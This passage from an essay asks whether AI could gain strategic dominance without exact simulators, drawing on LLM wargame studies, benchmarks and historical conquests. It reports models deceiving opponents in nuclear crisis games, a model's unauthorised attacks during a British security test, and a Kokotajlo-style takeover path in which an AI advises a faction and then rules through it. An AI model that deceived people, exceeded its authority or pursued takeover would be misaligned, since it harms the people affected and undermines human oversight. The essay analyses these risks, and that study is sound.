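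Language models train on thousands of such histories, along with memoirs, treaties, speeches and works of strategy. One reply to the objection is therefore that they can learn about people, institutions and past conflicts from this text, and that the reasoning they learn from mathematics and programming may carry over to war. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) take this side in *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames. They write that language models are quickly catching up with human experts at strategic planning, and expect the models to overtake the experts eventually.

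Good evidence for this reply would be a contest in which a model beat skilled people at something it had never practised. The contest would need enough episodes to rule out luck, and real events or fixed rules would have to settle the result, not another model's opinion. It should also be unfamiliar, because a model may have memorised good play in a famous game. For a similar reason, Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, test models on new strategic games generated by a program. They warn that success at a fixed set of well-known games may not carry over to the messier settings where people use the models.

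The first wargame studies focused more on whether language models would start wars than on whether they could win them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put models in charge of imaginary countries named after colours. When Orange attacked Purple, GPT-4, playing Green, built up its army, sought an alliance with powerful Blue and a trade deal with Yellow, and condemned Orange. Many real governments might have responded the same way, but several of the models tended to escalate.

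In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and failed to distinguish meaningfully between different kinds of opponent. The wording of the scenario also strongly affected the models' choices. Companies have since replaced these models several times.

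### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a much more detailed experiment. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, announced what it would do, and then chose its actual action. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of these options, but the simulation gave each one a number. Nuclear signalling began at 125, the use of battlefield nuclear weapons at 450 and threats against the enemy's homeland at 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Both sides acted at the same time. Between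 5% and 15% of nuclear-level actions accidentally became more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

Whether a scenario had a deadline made a large difference to who won. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
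| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The models deceived one another without being told to. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. When it took more serious actions, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents never adjusted, although they could see the record. Gemini was deliberately erratic, and wrote that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". Schelling and other Cold War strategists discussed both tactics, so the models may have learned them from books.

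The models also predicted each other fairly well. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by 85 points on average. But some of the worst mistakes came when a forecast mattered most. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

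US intelligence agencies made a similar mistake in September 1962, when they expected Khrushchev to follow past Soviet practice. Claude's error also shows that a model can analyze its opponent sensibly and still draw the wrong conclusion. On the same turn, Claude had noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it didn't account for this in its forecast.

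### How the simulation kept score

No model had practised Payne's game, so the models' play is some evidence that strategic ideas can carry over from text. The win rates are harder to interpret because of how the game was scored. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. Claude was 3.98 points ahead when it made its mistaken prediction on turn 11, and within two turns it had lost by at least five points.

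Under this rule, restraint is usually bad strategy. GPT-5.2's four losses without a deadline are therefore weak evidence about whether restraint would have been wrong in a real crisis. The simulation counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could still win. Payne describes territory as a stand-in for any advantage one side gains at the other's expense. That makes the game zero-sum, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev shared an interest in staying alive.

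The models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, as Kennedy did when he secretly promised to remove US missiles from Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis. These options ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one.

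The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, so something other than the deadline could have caused the change. Because no people played, the experiment can't show whether any of the models would have beaten a competent diplomat.

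### Where the aggression came from

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got very different results from a wargame in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the AI players set their own aims, and they tested nuclear weapons as a warning but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new battlefield nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without the tests. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players lost control of both the crisis and the nuclear weapons.

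League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause escalation more than the models' own tendencies do. Earlier in the year, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had suggested instead that models escalate because they learn from writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats far more than compromise. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times and admit that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because its players began without assigned goals and could write any move instead of choosing from a list.

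Researchers could separate these causes without much difficulty by running four versions of the same crisis, with and without an assigned goal, and with moves that are either free or chosen from a list. If nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of games in one version and 50% in another, about 15 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Human wargamers can rarely repeat a game 60 times, but language models can play the games in parallel.

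The third version matters for strategy as well as safety. A government that told a general to settle a border dispute would assume the general knew the border was not worth a nuclear war. If a model pursues the stated goal and gives too little weight to everything else, it has the same problem as a program trained with a reward for body counts, even though it was never trained on that reward. A better-written goal might solve this, but then much of the strategic judgement would come from the person who wrote it.

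Panda and Reddie also argued in War on the Rocks that a wargame between language models provides data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind conflict. This is a serious problem for predicting a real crisis. It matters less for testing whether AI can plan a war, because that test is about the AI's behaviour.

Studies that measure how closely models resemble people don't measure how skilled the models are. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' choices with those of human players over several rounds in four simulations of real-world crises. A model that chose as people do would be useful for rehearsing a negotiation, but it could also share their mistakes. In early 2022, a model that agreed with the best-informed American officials would have wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

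### Specialists and generalists

When a conflict can be simulated, specialised systems still seem to have an advantage over general-purpose models. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) describes a German research project that simulated about 5,000 fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels. Tactics written by language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents. The project also found that results depended less on the number or quality of the vessels than on how well their abilities worked together.

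This is evidence against the idea that general reasoning already makes practice unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about war as a whole, because specialists should do best in contests like a simulated sea fight. The agents needed to be good only at that simulation, which also determined the winner.

In cooperative games, whether specially trained programs outperform general-purpose language models depends on the game. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and help one another with a limited number of hints. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that programs trained for Hanabi by reinforcement learning get nearly perfect scores, while most language models barely score at all. In Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together, language models without special training match or beat programs trained for the game.

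Like the Diplomacy program DORA, the trained programs get much worse when they meet unfamiliar partners, but the language models don't. A language model has learned from text by millions of people, so it may be better at predicting what a stranger will do. Real conflicts involve many strangers, so this is some of the better evidence for the reply. But the language models in these tests did badly when they had to reason about a partner's beliefs, which is essential to deceiving an enemy or reassuring an ally.

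An American tournament will soon compare people directly with a specialist AI. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that Marines and other service members will fight an AI opponent in simulated battles with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so the final results are still months away.

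Even a decisive win for the machine would be little evidence of how well general-purpose models handle strategy. The AI opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, one of the creators of the poker program Libratus, and it uses game theory to choose and adapt its plans. The contest takes place in commercial wargaming software with fixed rules. A language model will be available to the human players, but only to discuss their mistakes after a game. The tournament could support the separate and more limited claim that the methods used for poker also work in a detailed combat simulation.

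### Forecasts, unfamiliar games and a shop

Forecasting comes closer to what the reply needs, because real events decide who was right. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people to give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, including some in armed conflicts. The answers can't be in the models' training data. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which for a forecast p is

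(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lower is better.

In October 2025 the institute put the average difficulty-adjusted score for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, at 0.081. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The leading models had been improving by about 0.016 a year without a simulator of world politics. At that rate they would catch up with the superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

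Barak and Edelman might answer that a model could match the best forecasters without beating them by much, since some events may be unpredictable for everyone. A strategist also needs to forecast what each possible choice would lead to. Nobody could have scored a forecast about the air strike that Kennedy rejected, because the strike never happened.

ARC-AGI-3, the test in which models face unfamiliar games without instructions, gives a score for each level that depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

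score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If people need 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model scores 25%. If it needs 200, it scores 1%. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the leading models scored less than 1%, although people could solve every game. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so that result is only a starting point. The scoring also gives a model that succeeds slowly almost the same score as one that fails. In war, however, a commander who needed ten times as many attempts as the enemy to understand a new weapon would probably lose first.

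Business simulations test whether a model can stick to a plan. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it reached $844. But some runs failed completely. In one, the model became convinced that it was the victim of a crime and tried to report a routine $2 daily fee to the FBI.

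In a harder version that covers a whole year, the best average rose from about $5,500 in November 2025 to about $8,000 in February 2026, though Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn $63,000. These large gains required no practice at running real vending machines.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a Claude model run a small real shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it stocked up on metal cubes that it then sold at a loss. The employees were mostly just curious, but they found weaknesses that the simulated customers had not. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an opponent in a real conflict would have far more reason to look for such weaknesses than the employees did.

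### When a language model is also the referee

Matlin and colleagues sort wargames into four groups by how open they are for the players and for the referee. Players may have to choose from a list of moves or may be free to propose anything, and the referee may have to follow fixed rules or may use judgement.

| | Referee follows fixed rules | Referee uses judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Players choose from set moves | Chess, Go, Stratego, StarCraft | Some Prussian staff exercises, scripted military training |
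| Players can propose or say anything | Diplomacy with negotiation | Seminar games, Model United Nations |

The famous AI victories are in the top left. Cicero is the main success in the bottom left, where players negotiate freely but fixed rules decide every battle. War and politics most resemble the bottom right, because a government can try almost anything and no rule book determines the result. Until recently, computers could hardly play such games. Now a language model can both play them and decide what happens, which makes it possible to run hundreds of games without people.

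Using a language model as referee also removes the fixed rules that made game results trustworthy. Hogan and Brennen, in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), built such a system and considered refereeing perhaps the hardest job to automate. They note that open-ended games depend on *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to make things up. The referee has to invent the consequences of moves nobody has made before, which makes the results unreliable.

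Suppose a language model compares 100 plans, as in the earlier example. Each has a 50% chance of success, but the best-looking one seems 75% likely to succeed. An independent referee would still rate that plan at 50% on average, but a copy of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes and confirm the 75%. The model would then appear to be an excellent strategist, and playing more games with that referee would not reveal the error.

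A referee can also be biased toward whoever presents a plan well. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies the practices of wargame referees to AI grading, cites a 2024 study by Wang, Li and colleagues on language models as judges. By changing the order in which ChatGPT saw two answers, they could make a weaker model appear to beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. A player who learned such tricks would win more wargames without becoming better at war.

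Armed forces have so far kept people involved. According to the US Army War College's War Room, teachers there used a language model in a wargame about the Pacific. After students presented their plans, the teachers agreed on the main results themselves. The model then compared the plans with course material and helped write a summary of what had happened. NATO went further in November 2025 with its Frontlines of Rasputitsa experiment. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes it as a test of language models across the whole range of wargaming work, to find out whether human-AI teams were viable.

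Even with a perfect referee, a wargame would differ from a war in important ways. Someone has already decided which facts belong in the scenario, while commanders in a war have to decide that themselves. The French high command failed in 1940 partly because it left out the Ardennes. Orders in a wargame also usually reach the units and are obeyed, which is less certain in a war. League and Dawson add that games give players a strong bias toward action, because people come to a wargame to do something. In a real crisis, a government's best choice is often to wait, as the Americans did for several days after starting the blockade of Cuba.

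### Margo Cohen's doubts

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever conduct a *matrix game* as experts do. In these games, players propose actions and argue about why they would work. Cohen thinks professional wargames exist mainly to study human decisions, and that language models are poor substitutes for people because they don't bring a grudge against the person running the game and draw on much more information than even a well-read official remembers. Cohen also doubts that a model would keep a secret, or stay within the rules when given an impossible task.

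Much of Cohen's argument is about how well AI imitates people. A general who never forgot anything and held no grudges would be unrealistic as a character in a wargame but might be very good at running a war. The argument is therefore a better reason to distrust AI wargames as predictions of human behaviour than to expect AI to be bad at strategy.

The doubts about secrets and rules do concern skill. An adviser that revealed a planned attack would be worse than useless, and so would one that followed its orders using methods its government had forbidden. Matlin and colleagues mention related problems in early experiments, in which language models reasoned badly when circumstances changed, invented facts and broke the rules of the game. Supporters of the reply can fairly say that these are faults of particular systems. Models have improved quickly at forecasting and at running a simulated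 business, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make them more reliable, so Cohen's word "ever" is hard to defend.

Better general ability might not remove every fault. The unauthorised attacks during the British security test in July 2026 were dangerous because the model that made them was very capable. Cohen also asks what a computer would count as victory. Human players usually understand that their country has to survive the game, even if nobody tells them. In League and Dawson's third version, Red's instructions covered only the border.

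## Did humans come to dominate without simulators?

Human players didn't learn from a simulator that their country has to survive, and people have never had a program that returned the true result of an ambush or a broken promise. They still drove many other large animals to extinction, and some societies conquered others far larger than themselves. This suggests a reply to the objection:

1. Humans came to dominate other large animals, and some human groups came to dominate others.
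2. None of them had an exact simulator, fixed rules or an agreed score.
3. So these conditions are not necessary for dominance in a real conflict.

Rendall and colleagues relied on the first kind of dominance when they compared people trying to control a superintelligence to gorillas trying to control people. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote about the second kind in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argued that small forces have conquered large regions despite "having very little data about the world when the conquest begins".

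The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is about dominance, while the objection is about intelligence. Locusts can strip a country's fields without any strategy, so the reply works only if the winners won largely because they thought better than the losers. Even then, the reply wouldn't make AlphaZero's results more informative about war or show how quickly a machine could learn to fight one. It would mainly count against the claim that real conflicts are too unpredictable for anyone to master.

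### People and other animals

Polynesians settled New Zealand in about 1300. Within roughly 150 years, and without planning to, they had wiped out the moa, flightless birds that could weigh more than 200 kilograms. The hunters could change their methods within a season, while the moa could adapt only by natural selection, over many generations. People fighting an AI would notice what it was doing and respond, so the AI would have to learn much faster than they did to have a similar advantage.

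Scientists disagree about what made people so adaptable. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others emphasise individual intelligence. They argue that people use what Pinker calls "mental models of the world" to work out causes and effects and to invent traps, weapons and poisons. If so, the learned world models in people's heads always served as a substitute for a simulator.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead credits accumulated culture, the knowledge that people copy from one another and improve over generations. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) supports this with the example of the British explorer John Franklin, whose ships became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846. His expedition included experienced Arctic travellers and carried food for three years and an extensive library. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Inuit had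 been raising children in the region for at least 700 years, as Boyd notes in *Culture*. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the local Inuit to teach him to hunt seals, make fur clothing and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

Knowledge can also disappear while intelligence stays the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but couldn't make them. They went without for about 40 years, until other Inuit arrived and showed them how.

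These cases show that intelligence wasn't enough, but they don't show that it was unimportant. Franklin's men and the Inuit were equally intelligent, so comparing them can show only the effect of culture. A chimpanzee that spent two winters with the Inuit who taught Amundsen would not have learned to build a sled. Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at understanding causes. Intelligence and culture could both explain human dominance, since people need a certain kind of mind to accumulate culture at all.

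If Henrich is right, a machine with only raw intelligence is at a disadvantage, but language models have already absorbed much of what people have written. Amundsen's success suggests that someone can learn in only two years what took centuries to develop. But he learned by working beside experts. The Polar Inuit could presumably have described a kayak, but they still couldn't build one. A model that has read thousands of accounts of negotiations may likewise struggle to win over a general.

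*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that groups innovate faster when they are large, diverse and well connected, up to a point. If everyone is too closely connected, an early success can crowd out better ideas. In 1900 more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric, but the cheap Model T helped displace them for most of a century. Thousands of copies of an AI could share a discovery immediately, which no human society can do. But they would tend to think alike, so they might all settle on the same mediocre strategy.

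### Three conquests

Kokotajlo's cases are closer to war between people and an AI, because the losers could plan, negotiate and learn. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro attacked the two largest empires in the Americas. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, tried to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of campaign | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
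| European soldiers | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, larger still | Several rich states, some with more cannons |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 in the final assault | Some Inca generals and their troops | Forces from rival states |
| Epidemic | From 1520 | Before he arrived | Not a factor |
| Main success | Took the capital in 1521 | Took the capital in 1533 | Took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz by 1515 |

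Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains the conquistadors' victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better. In his view, the invaders also had more strategic and diplomatic skill. They knew when they could break their word, and their opponents often misjudged them. Pizarro, for example, invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and took him hostage.

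In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI could therefore start small, by advising one human faction, then help it win and gradually become the real ruler. It wouldn't have to be stronger than the whole world at once, which seems to be required of Hoel's lone agent in Conquer the World.

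### Disease, allies and experience

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, objected that Old World diseases explain the American conquests better than technology or strategy do. An epidemic had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, and the civil war that followed had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. Africans already had some immunity to Old World diseases, and Barnett added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, though many African societies had no better technology than the Incas.

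The order of events in Mexico supports both sides. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in November 1519, before smallpox reached the capital, so he didn't need an epidemic to get that far. But the Aztecs drove him out the following summer, killing many of his men. He captured the city in 1521, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders, although by then he also had more allies and a small fleet.

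Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argued that even if disease had reduced the American empires' strength by 90%, the invaders would still have overcome enormous odds. This assumes that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its strength. It could lose nearly all its strength if the dead include the commanders and officials who hold it together. However, losses on that scale took decades in Mexico, and Cortés needed only two years. Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three history books.

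Local allies raise the harder question of whose victory it was. By Kokotajlo's figures, the Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors in the final battle. The other side had about as many, and around 1% of them were Spanish. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk drew on *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, to argue that local peoples were looking for allies against one another. Cortés and the Tlaxcalans, who were old enemies of the Aztecs, used each other. The Spanish also left local rulers and tax systems largely in place at first, and took a very long time to establish direct control.

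On this account, 500 men joined a rebellion that was ready to break out and came to lead it, rather than defeating an empire of millions on their own. Coming to lead it still took skill, and an AI could find plenty of human factions with enemies. But a newcomer can exploit divisions only where they exist, and people who recognised a common threat might put theirs aside.

Kokotajlo's explanation of the invaders' skill weakens his argument the most. He says they had experience that their opponents lacked. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts in Africa for most of a century. Pizarro, who couldn't read, was already in the Americas when Cortés took Mexico, and later used a similar strategy. These men had practised in real conquests instead of simulated ones. That supports the view that strategic skill can be learned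 slowly and at great cost, which many people who accept the objection already believe.

An AI would have no experience of conquest, but Kokotajlo suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". The comparison depends on this assumption, and we can't test it against the conquests, because he doesn't claim that the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs.

The other side can also gain experience. The Spanish in Chile captured a Mapuche boy named Lautaro, who then looked after the horses of their governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Lautaro escaped, taught his people how the Spanish fought, and led the army that killed Valdivia in 1553. The Mapuche kept most of their land for another three centuries. Japan also faced much better-armed powers in the 1850s, but it had seen what happened to China, and it modernised without losing its independence.

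### Technology and luck

Technology may explain more than Kokotajlo allows, especially in Afonso's case. The Portuguese had better ships, and could move their few soldiers and cannons to whichever port they chose. They also won on land, so ships don't explain all of their success. But Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the route through the Red Sea open to rival merchants.

The Spanish had a limited advantage on land. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton, which was more comfortable and protected them almost as well. Horses were probably more important, because the Aztecs and Incas had never had to stop a cavalry charge.

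If technology decided these wars, they are weak evidence about strategic skill but still a warning about AI. Engineers can test ships and guns without fighting a war, so a machine could gain a technological lead by practising tasks with clear scores. Organisation is harder to test. Cortés fought other Spaniards halfway through his campaign, and Pizarro's followers fought a civil war, but the local rulers did not regain control in either case.

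People also remember winners. An army that grows from 500 soldiers to 100,000 has to double in size almost eight times. If each doubling has a 90% chance of success, the chance of eight in a row is 43%. That falls to 10% if each doubling has a 75% chance, and to one in 256 with even odds. If a dozen commanders each had a 10% chance of succeeding all eight times, at least one probably would, and people might attribute his luck to genius.

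Kokotajlo says he didn't pick three lucky cases from many failures. The Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and both fell. He knew of perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions, which mostly found little and starved. But the same methods produced very different results when the opponent was organised differently. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the Spanish force that Cortés defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, weapons similar to Cortés's and a great deal of experience. Local people resisted, he found no empire whose ruler he could capture, and only four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico.

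### Evolution as training

Defenders of the objection can also challenge the second premise, since humans did have a long and extensive training process. The human brain grew much larger over about two million years, or 80,000 generations. More than 100 billion people have probably been born, over 600 times the number of games Ataraxos played against itself. Natural selection had a consistent score, the number of surviving descendants, and real life contains no model error.

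Evolution favoured people who could find food, raise children and get on with their neighbours. Their descendants used the same abilities to besiege cities, negotiate with emperors and build empires, none of which evolution had selected for. This is evidence that skill can carry over from one kind of task to a very different one, as supporters of general-purpose AI expect. Evolution was also slow, because each life and death affects only which genes become more common. A language model, by contrast, can learn from a written account of someone else's mistake.

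People also rehearse mentally, much as MuZero searches its learned model. A general can imagine an attack, consider how the enemy would reply and change the plan. Staff colleges and wargames make rehearsal more systematic, but Cortés had neither. Human history therefore shows that dominance doesn't require an exact simulator, but it doesn't show how good an inexact one has to be.

### Do more intelligent people make better leaders?

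If intelligence brings power, it should help people reach the top and succeed there. Barak and Edelman question this using Swedish figures from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which matched politicians and other professionals to their scores on military entrance tests, taken at about 18. The tests covered almost all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980. One score measured reasoning, and the other was a leadership rating that psychologists gave after an interview. The table converts both into standard deviations above the male average.

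| Occupation | Reasoning | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Doctors reason better than chief executives on average, as Barak and Edelman say. But among chief executives, scores rise with company size, and members of parliament outscore mayors, who outscore ordinary councillors. Politicians also outscore their brothers, so family background can't explain the whole pattern.

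The test gives its highest mark, 9, to the top 4%, so it can't identify the top 0.1%, where Barak and Edelman would look for leaders if intelligence were the key. Still, if large companies hired their chief executives only from the top 0.1%, those executives would average 9 rather than the actual 6.7.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men and reached a similar conclusion. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for reasoning, and in the top 5% on a combination of reasoning, personality and height. For every head of a large company, there were more than 100 managers who had a better combination than the median head but didn't get such a job. These traits explained little about leaders' pay or the size of their companies, and even less about how they ran them. Ability seems to help people become leaders, but there is only weak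 evidence that it makes them much more successful afterwards.

Research on earnings is also divided, though earning a high salary is not much like winning a war. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that average ability among Swedish men stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, and that the top 1% scored slightly lower than those just below them. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary study of Finland, found no such plateau, and average ability there rose faster near the top. Nobody has explained why the results differ.

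Even if reasoning and leadership are only weakly correlated among people, a much larger advantage in reasoning could still matter a great deal. Suppose companies choose the best one man in a thousand on leadership. That group would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in leadership. If it averages 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning, the correlation is 0.84/3.4, or about 0.25. If the same linear relationship continued, a mind 20 standard deviations above average in reasoning would be expected to be 5 above average in leadership, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches.

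No data justify extending the line that far, and it could flatten or steepen. But a flat line among people wouldn't settle the matter. Even if cleverer chimpanzees were no more likely to lead their groups, people would still decide which forests chimpanzees get to live in.

Henrich's work gives a reason to doubt that AI could repeat this leap. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees came from accumulating culture, which people can already do, so extra intelligence might give AI a smaller advantage over humans. An AI could still gain a new advantage if one copy could learn a skill and pass it directly to all the others. People can't do this, so everyone who wants to hunt seals as the Inuit did has to spend years learning how.
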